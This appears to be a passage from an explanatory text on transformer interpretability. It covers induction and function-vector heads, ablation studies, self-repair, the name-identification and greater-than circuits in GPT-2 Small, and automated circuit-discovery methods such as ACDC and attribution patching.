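Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time from every saved copy of their 12 small models and measured the loss on 10,000 texts. In the attention-only models, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. For small models with MLPs, they considered the evidence only suggestive.

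Removing most of the *other* heads made the token-loss difference larger, which would seem to mean that damage improved in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of language or from the context. Suppose that removing a head raises the loss from 2.3 to 2.6 at the 50th token, where there is little context, and from 1.9 to 2.0 at the 500th, where the model can make up for most of the damage by copying. The difference grows from 0.4 to 0.6, although the model has become worse at both positions.

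In a replication published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research replaced heads' attention in two-layer models with idealised patterns and measured how much of the increase in loss from ablation this avoided. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token avoided 99 per cent of the increase. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact matches avoided about 65 per cent, and adding matches on two consecutive tokens avoided another 10 percentage points. The remaining quarter or so depended on attention that these patterns leave out.

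Testing attention heads by removing them takes a lot of compute in large models, and Olsson and colleagues had no such tests for those models. A larger model has more heads to test, and each test takes more compute, so the total compute grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 1.33. By that rule, a model 1,000 times larger needs about 10,000 times as much compute.

### Few-shot tasks in larger models

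Removing heads in groups takes much less compute. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ranked the heads of two open-weight models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, by their attention on repeated random tokens. They replaced the outputs of the top 1 or 3 per cent of heads (about 10 or 31 of Llama's 1,024) with those heads' average output on ordinary prose. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

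Their tasks used meaningless labels, so the models could learn what the labels meant only from the prompt. In the repetition task, letter sequences such as "Q A Q A" had the label "Foo" and random ones had "Bar". In the word-pair task, the model had to distinguish a fruit followed by an animal from a piece of furniture followed by a profession. The prompt for "mango shark" never included another pair with "mango", so the model could not match on that word. The four-way version had four kinds of pair and 20 examples, and the others below had 10.

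| Accuracy (%) | Intact | 1% induction | 1% random | 3% induction | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama, four-way pairs | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
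| InternLM2, four-way pairs | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples in the prompt improved accuracy over none on ordinary classification tasks. When they removed the 1 per cent of Llama's heads with the highest induction scores, this benefit fell by 63.8 per cent on a task of classifying sentences as subjective or objective, whereas removing random heads reduced it by 11.8 per cent. On film reviews the benefit fell by 113 per cent, so the examples slightly lowered accuracy. On hate-speech detection, however, removing induction heads reduced the benefit no more than removing random heads did.

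Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens. In Llama, this did nearly as much damage as removal. In InternLM2, it did more. With 3 per cent of heads affected, accuracy on the repetition task fell to 61.2 per cent, compared with 72.5 per cent after removal. They took this to mean that the heads depend on their induction pattern. The damage may also occur because attention weights must sum to one, so a blocked head attends elsewhere and writes something misleading, while the average output used in removal is fairly neutral.

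For the letter tasks, the blocked tokens included the labels, which follow the earlier colons. The test therefore shows that these heads need to attend to the labels, but not that they copy them. Crosbie and Shutova also note that removing one mechanism can't show whether others contribute.

The results also depend on how the answer is scored. They compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels, so the model always gave a valid answer. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) instead scored whatever token Llama-3.1-8B produced next. Zeroing three or more induction heads reduced the model's recall on letter sequences with a pattern by about 75 per cent. But the paper also reports broken outputs, so some of the errors may come from a failure to answer properly rather than a failure to detect the pattern.

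### Function vectors

A head that attends to the examples might pass on a description of the task instead of a label. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for such heads in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They shuffled the answers in few-shot prompts so that the examples no longer showed the task, then replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output on correct prompts for that task. If this made the right answer more likely, the head must carry information about the task.

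The ten strongest heads were mostly in the early-middle layers. A function vector is the sum of such heads' average outputs for one task. Adding it to the residual stream can make the model perform the task without useful examples. Some of these heads attend to the prompt much as induction heads do, but not all of them show the induction pattern on repeated tokens.

Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia series, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2. For a head *a* they calculated

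$$
S_I(a)=\sum_{i=1}^{50}a_{r'_i\to r_{i+1}},\qquad
S_{FV}(a)=f(\tilde p\mid a:=\bar a^{\,t})[y]-f(\tilde p)[y]
$$

S_I is the usual induction score. It is measured on 50 random tokens, *r*, followed by the same 50 again, *r′*, and divided by the total attention to give a number from 0 to 1. Yin and Steinhardt averaged it over 1,000 sequences. In the function vector score S_FV, *p̃* is a prompt with shuffled answers, *āᵗ* is the head's average output on correct prompts for task *t*, and *f*(…)[*y*] is the probability the model gives the right answer *y*. For example, if the model gives "Tokyo" a probability of 0.05 after "Japan" in a list of countries with shuffled capitals, and replacing one head's output with *āᵗ* raises this to 0.12, the head scores 0.07 on that prompt.

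The induction heads and function vector heads were the top 2 per cent of heads by each score. In seven models the two groups had no head in common, and in the other five they shared 5 to 15 per cent. For the smallest models, the lack of overlap is weak evidence that the groups are distinct, since 2 per cent of Pythia-70M's 48 heads is a single head. In a model with 1,024 heads, each group has about 20. But the two scores were correlated, and in most models the typical function vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

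### Which heads few-shot learning needs

This correlation complicates ablation, because removing heads by induction score also removes some that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran each test in two versions. In the plain version, they ranked heads by induction score or function vector score and removed the top 1 to 20 per cent. In the version with exclusion, they spared heads in the top 2 per cent by the other score.

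They measured accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks, none of which they had used to calculate the function vector scores. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average across the task dataset. In the plain version of the experiment, removing function vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, which in turn lowered it more than removing random heads. As they removed more heads, the curves for function vector heads and induction heads converged, as one would expect when the two groups increasingly overlap.

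With exclusion, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters did about as little damage as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy. The two groups had similar effects in the 70-million-parameter model, and the gap between them widened with model size. The main results also held when Yin and Steinhardt set the removed heads' outputs to zero (zero ablation) or replaced each one with the output of another random head.

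In models below about 160 million parameters, removing induction heads or function vector heads affected the token-loss difference no more than removing random heads did. Above 345 million, removing induction heads reduced it more than removing function vector heads did, although this gap narrowed as models grew. Removing a head can therefore impair the prediction of late tokens without much effect on few-shot accuracy.

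*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* gives three reasons why earlier papers reached different conclusions. The most important is that Olsson and colleagues measured the token-loss difference, not few-shot accuracy. Another is that Crosbie and Shutova did not separate induction heads from those that also carry function vectors. The third is that much of the detailed work used small models, in which the two groups of heads differ less in importance.

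The choice of tasks probably contributed too. In Crosbie and Shutova's experiments, the right label normally appears among the examples, so a head can supply it by copying. Many of the tasks Yin and Steinhardt used come from collections of translations, antonyms and facts, where the answer usually has to come from the model's weights.

The comparison also favours function vector heads somewhat. Their score measures how much a head changes the answer to a few-shot prompt, while the induction score measures only attention on random tokens. Heads selected for their effect on some few-shot prompts will probably matter more for others too, and testing on new tasks reduces this advantage without removing it. The exclusion is also incomplete, because a function vector head just outside the top 2 per cent for induction may still do a fair amount of induction. These points don't explain why removing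 up to a fifth of all heads, chosen by induction score, did so little damage in the larger models as long as the main function vector heads stayed.

### Heads that change during training

Yin and Steinhardt also scored the heads of the seven Pythia models at eight points in training. Strong induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and function vector heads at about 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising as function vector scores grew.

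Many of the final function vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose. No head changed from a function vector head to an induction head. Eight checkpoints are too few to show exactly when a head changes, but the heads changed in the same direction in all seven models.

Yin and Steinhardt propose two explanations, which they call conjectures. In the one they find better supported, induction heads are an early version of function vector heads, and the model replaces the simple mechanism once it has learned a more effective one. This doesn't account for function vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout training. In the other, a head that seems to change is polysemantic, performing both induction and another task, and its induction score falls as its attention becomes more varied. But if function vectors depended on this combination,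 removing function vector heads with low induction scores should do less damage than it does. Yin and Steinhardt also speculate that function vector heads compute something more abstract than induction heads, since function vector heads appear later in training and in deeper layers.

The Hapax models from Şahin and colleagues limit the first conjecture. They formed function vector heads and learned few-shot tasks with almost no strong induction heads, so a strong induction stage is apparently unnecessary. Heads may still usually go through that stage in ordinary training, where they already read from useful positions and mainly need to change what they write.

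### Harder patterns and other architectures

Induction heads seem to matter most when the answer is in the prompt but isn't easy to find. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5 models sequences made of chunks such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a" in random order. After "c", the next token is "a" in the second chunk and "b" in the third, so attending equally to everything that followed "c" isn't enough to predict the right token. In a harder version, the order of the chunks also followed repeating patterns.

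The models learned to predict both kinds of sequence from the prompt. When Saanum and colleagues zeroed all induction heads, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model became much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect. Some induction heads in later layers had learned to attend only to matches from the right kind of chunk, while earlier ones attended to all matches.

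In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Saanum and colleagues also removed a previous-token head in the layer just before one of these selective induction heads. According to the simple circuit, the induction head should then have failed to find the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token. It still found them, presumably with the help of other previous-token heads, but almost completely lost the ability to choose the ones in the right context. The previous-token head had therefore been passing on information about more than one token.

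*Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) compared heads with MLP layers on a simpler copying task. In eight small models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, the strongest induction head scored between 0.87 and 0.98. Zeroing this head damaged copying clearly more than zeroing random heads in OPT-125M and two Pythia models, but the effect was weak in the GPT-2 family. Zeroing the MLP block in the same layer did about as much damage or more. In Pythia-70M, zeroing the MLP block lowered the copying score by 2.16, while zeroing the head lowered it by 1.41.

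A large effect from removing part of a model is not enough to identify that part as the copying mechanism. Removing an MLP block, which is much larger than one head, may disrupt many things besides copying, so the effect doesn't show that MLPs do the copying. Doan and colleagues also found a large effect when they zeroed up to 250 of the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, choosing neurons in the last layers that become more active when the model repeats itself. Recall on the pattern tasks fell by as much as 60 per cent.

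How a model acquires its layers also affects which heads it relies on. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated Yin and Steinhardt's ablations on three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The first was an ordinary model with 3 billion parameters and 36 layers. The second, a "grown" model, started with four layers and reached 36 by repeatedly duplicating some of them during training. The copies could then change independently. The third, a "looped" model, had 28 layers and ran eight of them twice.

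In all three models, few-shot performance depended more on function vector heads, while the token-loss difference depended more on induction heads. However, when Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the heads, losing induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one on both measures. With 9 per cent of heads removed, the damage from losing function vector heads largely levelled off after the early tokens, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing along the text. Induction heads eventually became the more important group for predicting late tokens in the grown and looped models, but not in the ordinary one.

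The grown model's 12 strongest induction heads descended from only four heads in its original layers, and ten of them came from just two of those four. Duplication had copied a mechanism that the model learned early. The relative importance of the two kinds of head can therefore differ between transformers, even those trained on the same data.

### Self-repair

When researchers remove part of a model, later parts often change their output in ways that offset some of the loss. Researchers can measure this self-repair by comparing a head's direct effect with the total effect of removing it. The direct effect is what the head's output adds to the logit of the correct token through the unembedding, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the head is removed and the rest of the model runs as usual. If a head adds 0.5 directly but removing it lowers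 the logit by only 0.2, later parts have repaired 0.3.

McGrath and colleagues measured both for every layer of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays. After they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. These reactions were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Researchers had earlier suggested that models learn self-repair from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, but this model was trained without dropout.

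The two reactions have different implications for the importance of a head, even when removing it has the same total effect. The numbers here are made up:

| | Head adds | Later parts add, head present | Later parts add, head removed | Fall in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Erasure | 3 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

With backup, the head supplies 3 in normal use, so ablation understates its role. If the cause is erasure, later layers always cancel most of what the head writes, so its net contribution is 1 and the direct effect overstates its role. Distinguishing the two cases requires measuring the later parts of the model before and after the removal, as McGrath and colleagues did.

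Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from several families of models on ordinary text and found self-repair, in which later parts of the model compensate for the missing head. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For the same head, it might make up for almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another, where removing the head improved the prediction.

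Part of the repair comes from layer normalisation, which divides the final residual stream by a number *S* proportional to its length. If removing a head shortens the stream, the new divisor *S′* is smaller and every remaining contribution grows. When no other part reacts, the change in the logit is

$$
\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}
$$

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Take a head that adds 0.5 to a logit of 15, and suppose its removal makes *S* 2 per cent larger than *S′*. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2 per cent change of scale has repaired more than half of the damage. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30 per cent of self-repair to this effect. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the divisor shrank in all cases after zero ablation, 99 per cent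 after mean ablation and 91 per cent after resample ablation.

Erasure also seems to be common in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the network tended to partly reverse the previous layer's output. The cosine similarity between the two outputs averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction. If the next layer corrects a head's output in this way, removing the head also removes the correction. GPT-2 and the Phi models did not show this pattern, but GPT-2 does show self-repair, so these corrections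 can't be its only cause.

Self-repair can also distort estimates of which heads matter. If either of two heads can do a job, removing only one has little effect, so neither appears to matter, as happened with the redundant induction heads in the small models of Singh and colleagues. The circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to predict names has backup heads that become active only when the main ones are missing. Ranking heads by the total effect of removing them may therefore miss the heads that normally perform the task. Ranking by direct effect can instead miss heads that act through other heads. A previous-token head, for example, may add nothing to the correct logit itself but be essential to the induction head that does.

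Crosbie and Shutova, like Yin and Steinhardt, removed heads in groups. This prevents heads in the same group from compensating for one another, though heads outside the group still can. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the main function vector heads, the function vector heads may have partly compensated. The small loss of accuracy shows that the larger models could manage few-shot tasks without those induction heads, but the induction heads may still have contributed before they were removed.

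## Circuits for single tasks in full language models

Removing heads shows which ones a model needs, but not what information they pass to one another. To learn this, researchers choose a task narrow enough to specify what a right answer requires, then trace the answer back through the model one connection at a time. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did this in *Interpretability in the Wild* for how GPT-2 Small chooses between two names.

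The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates and 100 first names. Over 100,000 prompts, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. The right name's probability averaged 49 per cent, and its logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's. A model could do this task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other.

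### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later part of the model at once. It therefore can't tell whether the head affects the answer itself or does so by way of another head. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which changes only the connection from one part, the sender, to another, the receiver:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lisa gave a drink to". Save all activations from both runs.
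2. Run the original prompt again with every head's output fixed at its original value, except the sender's, which comes from the altered prompt. The MLP layers and layer normalisation run as usual.
3. Record what the receiver would now compute, for example its query.
4. Run the original prompt once more with this recorded value in the receiver, and let everything after it react. The fall in the logit difference measures how much the connection matters.

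Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference directly and another 1 by changing where a later head attends. Activation patching gives a single figure of about 3. Path patching gives 2 if the receiver is the logits and 1 if it is the later head's query. The "direct" effect in path patching still includes effects that pass through MLP layers, because the method recomputes those layers.

Wang and colleagues first found the few heads with the largest direct effects on the logits. They then made those heads the receivers, looked for the heads that influenced them, and repeated this step backwards through the model.

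### Twenty-six heads in seven classes

The search produced the following circuit. The positions refer to the example prompt.

| Class | Heads | Position | Attends to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | First "John" | Records at "went" that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that "John" is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
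| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | "went" | Gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Final "to" | Second "John" | Steers the name movers away from the first "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Final "to" | Names | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Final "to" | Varies | Copies names mainly when the name movers are missing |

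The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John. The circuit uses all three kinds of composition. The previous-token heads change the induction heads' keys, the induction and duplicate-token heads supply the values that the S-inhibition heads move, and the S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries.

Several experiments support the roles in the table. Wang and colleagues tested whether name movers copy names in general by passing the vectors of many names through each head's OV matrix and the unembedding. The name's logit was among the five highest more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. When they patched the path from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John".

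The negative name movers make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads reduce the loss when the model is wrong by making it less confident. The backup heads are an example of self-repair. Removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent.

### Induction heads that point

On repeated text, an induction head at the second "John" would raise the logit of "went". That would be useless here, since the sentence continues with "gave". The S-inhibition heads instead use the induction head's output for information about the first "John", which could be the name itself, its position, or both.

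Wang and colleagues separated the two by replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts. In some prompts, "Mary" and the first "John" had changed places, which reversed the position signal. In others, different names stood in the same positions, which left the position signal intact but made the name signal irrelevant. The results fitted a simple sum:

$$
\text{logit}(\text{Mary})-\text{logit}(\text{John})\approx 2.31\,s_{\text{pos}}+0.99\,s_{\text{name}}
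$$

Each *s* is 1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and *s*_name is 0 for an unrelated name. If only the position signal is reversed, the formula predicts −1.32. The measured value was −0.99, so the model favoured "John" even though the name signal was still correct.

The position signal comes from the induction and duplicate-token heads. Replacing their outputs with those from prompts where the repeated name was in a different position lowered the logit difference by at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8 per cent of that effect. So these heads pass on a pointer to the earlier "John". The pointer is probably relative ("so many tokens back"), because lengthening the text before the sentence made no difference.

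Two of the four induction heads also pass the standard test on repeated random tokens. Wang and colleagues call the other two "fuzzy" because their attention is less concentrated. The two previous-token heads scored highest in the model for attending to the previous token. The same head can therefore do one job in repeated text and another in this sentence, depending on which later heads read its output. An induction score alone would not have revealed the second job. Wang and colleagues did not work out how an induction head encodes the position.

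### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit as a whole by replacing the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over prompts that used the same template but had three different names. This keeps information about grammar and removes information about which name is repeated. Let *M* be the whole model, *C* the circuit, *C* ∖ *K* the circuit without a set of heads *K*, and *F* the average logit difference between the right and wrong names.

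**Faithfulness** requires the circuit alone to perform like the model:

$$
|F(M)-F(C)|\ \text{is small}
$$

The gap was 0.46, or 13 per cent of the model's 3.56, so the circuit was 87 per cent faithful. A smaller version with 13 heads and no backup or negative name movers had a gap of only 0.1. Half of the circuit would therefore seem unnecessary if faithfulness were the only criterion.

**Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when both lose the same heads:

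$$
|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|\ \text{is small for every}\ K\subseteq C
$$

This test is meant to catch redundancy. Suppose a model contains two separate circuits for a task, and either is enough to perform it. A researcher who finds only the first will measure perfect faithfulness. But removing that circuit's heads from both the circuit and the full model leaves an empty circuit and a model that can still perform the task.

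With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets *K*, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. The gaps were small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. The 13-head version had much larger gaps on these sets, which is the main evidence that the other 13 heads belong in the circuit. Wang and colleagues then searched for sets with large gaps by adding one head at a time, each time drawing a random selection of heads and choosing the one that widened the gap most. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference, and the 13-head version had similarly large ones. The sets mixed heads from several classes, so it was hard to tell from them what the circuit lacked.

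**Minimality** requires every head *v* in the circuit to matter in at least some situation:

$$
|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|\ \text{is large for some}\ K\subseteq C\setminus\{v\}
$$

For example, without any S-inhibition heads the circuit's logit difference was 0.24. Restoring one of the four raised it to 1.01, an increase equal to 22 per cent of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. Every head passed the test, but the threshold was low enough to admit two backup heads that changed the result by only about 1 per cent.

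All three tests left the MLP layers in place. The model could still do the task without any single MLP layer except the first, but when all the later ones were removed together, it gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. The 26 heads therefore explain how information about the names moves between positions, but not what the MLP layers contribute. The scores also depend on the method of ablation, so a different method could change the 87 per cent figure.

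### Changing the prompt

If the model discards repeated names, it should have trouble when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence that mentions Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", before the sentence where John gives her something. As a control, they used the same text with "John" in the inserted sentence.

| Prompt | Logit difference | Probability of right name | Wrong name preferred |
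|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra "John" | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra "Mary" | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The circuit correctly predicts which addition causes errors, but not how often. A model that relied only on repetition would have no reason to choose "Mary" here and should be wrong about half the time. The actual error rate is lower, so something else must favour "Mary" in most cases. Wang and colleagues observed that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", but did not trace the mechanism further. They conceded that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

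*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that in 2024 Nainani and colleagues tested the name circuit on variants of the prompt and found that the model reused it with additional input connections. If so, the published circuit is incomplete but not wrong.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt and found that the circuits fell into distinct groups. In GPT-2 Small, the groups depended strongly on which name came first, while in Pythia-160M they depended on smaller differences in wording. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with both orders of names, so their 26 heads may combine more than one way of finding the answer.

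### Greater-than: from attention heads to MLP layers

The name task can be solved by moving and copying tokens, which attention heads do best. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studies a task that also needs a calculation. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32. On average, GPT-2 Small gave such numbers 81.7 percentage points more probability than the rest.

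For path patching, Hanna and colleagues changed the start year to end in 01. A component that normally favours years after 32 then favours any year after 01, including wrong ones. The resulting circuit has seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 and the MLP layers 8 to 11, counting from 0. The heads attend from the end of the prompt to the "32" and write that number into the residual stream without comparing it with anything. MLP layers 9 and 10 raise the logits of the years above 32, and layer 11 does the same for roughly the first 50 years after 32. Layer 8 acts mostly through the other three MLP layers.

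A single neuron in an MLP layer cannot do the comparison, because its output weights fix which years' scores it raises, and its activation only makes this effect stronger or weaker. The comparison needs a different set of years for every start year, which several neurons can produce together. Suppose three neurons each add one unit to the scores of years above 20, 40 and 60 respectively, and each is active only when the start year is above its threshold. For a start year of 45, the first two are active, so years above 40 receive 2 units, those from 21 to 40 receive 1, and earlier years receive none. With more neurons, the scores can increase in finer steps.

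The actual neurons are less tidy, but the sum of the ten most important of the 3,072 in layer 10 gave a rough version of greater-than. It is less clear how they recognise the start year. The residual stream represented start years in order from low to high, but removing the dimensions that showed this order made little difference to the model's answers.

When Hanna and colleagues ran the altered prompts through everything except the circuit, the model's preference for valid years was still 72.7 points. When they did the opposite, it preferred invalid years by 36.6 points. They then kept only the circuit's connections and tried other prompts:

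- With "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17", where YY stands for the start year, the circuit recovered 98.8 per cent of performance.
- With a price that "ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17", it recovered 88.9 per cent.
- With an increasing list of years, it recovered only 67.8 per cent. Adding one MLP layer and two heads raised this to 90.3 per cent.

The same circuit also leads GPT-2 Small to wrongly predict years after 1732 when given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17". But on "1732 is smaller than 17", which this circuit could have solved, the model uses other parts of the network and repeats 32. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorisation and a general ability to compare numbers.

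### The same heads in another task

If every task had its own circuit, describing them all would be no easier than describing the whole model. The greater-than circuit is discouraging in this respect because it shares almost nothing with the circuit for names. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found two tasks whose circuits overlap more in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of the model. One was the name task. In the other, the prompt gave a solved example and then listed three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model had to give the colour of one of them.

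Path patching identified 32 heads as important for at least one of the tasks, and 25 of them (78 per cent) were important for both. As in the name task, induction and duplicate-token heads in the colour task detect the repeated word ("pencil"), and mostly the same mover heads copy the answer. Between these two steps, three "content gatherer" heads direct the mover heads' attention towards the right words, whereas the three S-inhibition heads in the name task direct it away from the wrong ones. Blocking the content gatherers' attention to the question lowered accuracy to 35 per cent, about the same as guessing among three colours.

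GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6 per cent of the colour questions correctly. Its S-inhibition heads were active but attended to all three colours, so they did not rule out the wrong ones. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent and no correct answer became wrong. Changing the S-inhibition heads alone raised accuracy to 81.5 per cent. The mover heads also attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit.

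Part of this gain is unsurprising, since the researchers supplied the heads with information about which colours were wrong. The intervention does not show that the model could have identified those colours on its own. The change in the mover heads is better evidence, because the researchers did not alter those heads directly. The mover heads responded to a signal from the S-inhibition heads in the colour task, just as they do in the name task.

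### Multiple-choice questions in a 70-billion-parameter model

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied the same methods to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They chose multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, partly because smaller versions of the model could not answer them in the usual form, by giving a letter. The 7-billion-parameter version was right 32 per cent of the time when scored on the text of the answers but only 26 per cent, near chance, when it had to give the letter. The large model scored 68 per cent with letters. Lieberum and colleagues studied how the large model produces the letter for the answer it has selected, but not how it selects that answer.

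They calculated every part's direct contribution to the right letter's logit. Just 45 parts (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80 per cent of the positive contributions. Replacing these parts' activations with those from a prompt with a different right answer was enough to move most of the model's performance to the new answer. Their most interesting finding was a group of "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the right letter and copy it. Other heads, called content gatherers, first bring information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt, where the correct letter heads use it in their queries.

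It is less clear what information the correct letter heads use. Lieberum and colleagues reduced the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without any loss of performance on ordinary questions. They guessed that these dimensions represent "the Nth item in a list", which should work for any labels. But when random capitals replaced A, B, C and D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With the digits 1 to 4, the whole model did badly and the heads hardly attended to the labels. The heads evidently use some general information about order, together with something specific to the letters A to D.

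The methods for finding important parts worked on a model hundreds of times larger than GPT-2 Small, but it was no easier to say what the parts represent. The study examined only the last stage of the task in detail. The ranking of parts was also uncertain, because the two with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, for reasons Lieberum and colleagues could not explain.

### Automating the search

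Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, mostly repeated patching. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the patching in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph whose edges are the connections between heads, MLP layers, input and output, and removes edges one by one to leave a smaller graph.

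The algorithm starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each part, it takes the incoming edges in turn and replaces what flows along them with the value from an altered prompt. It then measures how far the smaller graph's predictions are from the model's, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. An edge is deleted for good if

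$$
D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{without edge}})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau
$$

where *τ* is a threshold that the researcher chooses. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's 32,000 edges, all of which Hanna and colleagues had already found by hand. Other results depended heavily on the settings. On two tiny transformers with known algorithms, ACDC did poorly with replacement values from altered inputs but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros. It also tended to miss the negative name movers. Removing a part that works against the right answer improves the score, so a search that rewards only good performance tends to remove it.

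Redundancy causes a similar problem. If either of two heads is enough, removing the first one tested has little effect, so it is dropped from the circuit, and the second is kept because it has become essential. Conmy and colleagues found that the order of testing changed the result in one case. Their standard of comparison was also uncertain, because the hand-made circuits probably contain errors.

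ACDC runs the model about once for every edge, which becomes very slow in large models. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, estimates the effect of every patch at once. If *a* is a part's output on the original prompt, *a′* its output on the altered one, and *L* the measure of performance, then

$$
L(a')-L(a)\approx(a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}
$$

This is a first-order approximation, so it treats *L* as a straight line near the original value. Two forward runs give all the outputs, and one backward run gives all the gradients.

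The estimate fails where the model is far from linear. In the A B C A example, where B received almost all of the induction head's attention, patching B's score from 5 to 0 lowers its attention from 0.98 to 0.25. This is a fall of 0.73, but the estimate predicts only 0.10. A common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over points between the two values. With enough points, it gives the correct 0.73 in this example.

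### Tracing signals between heads

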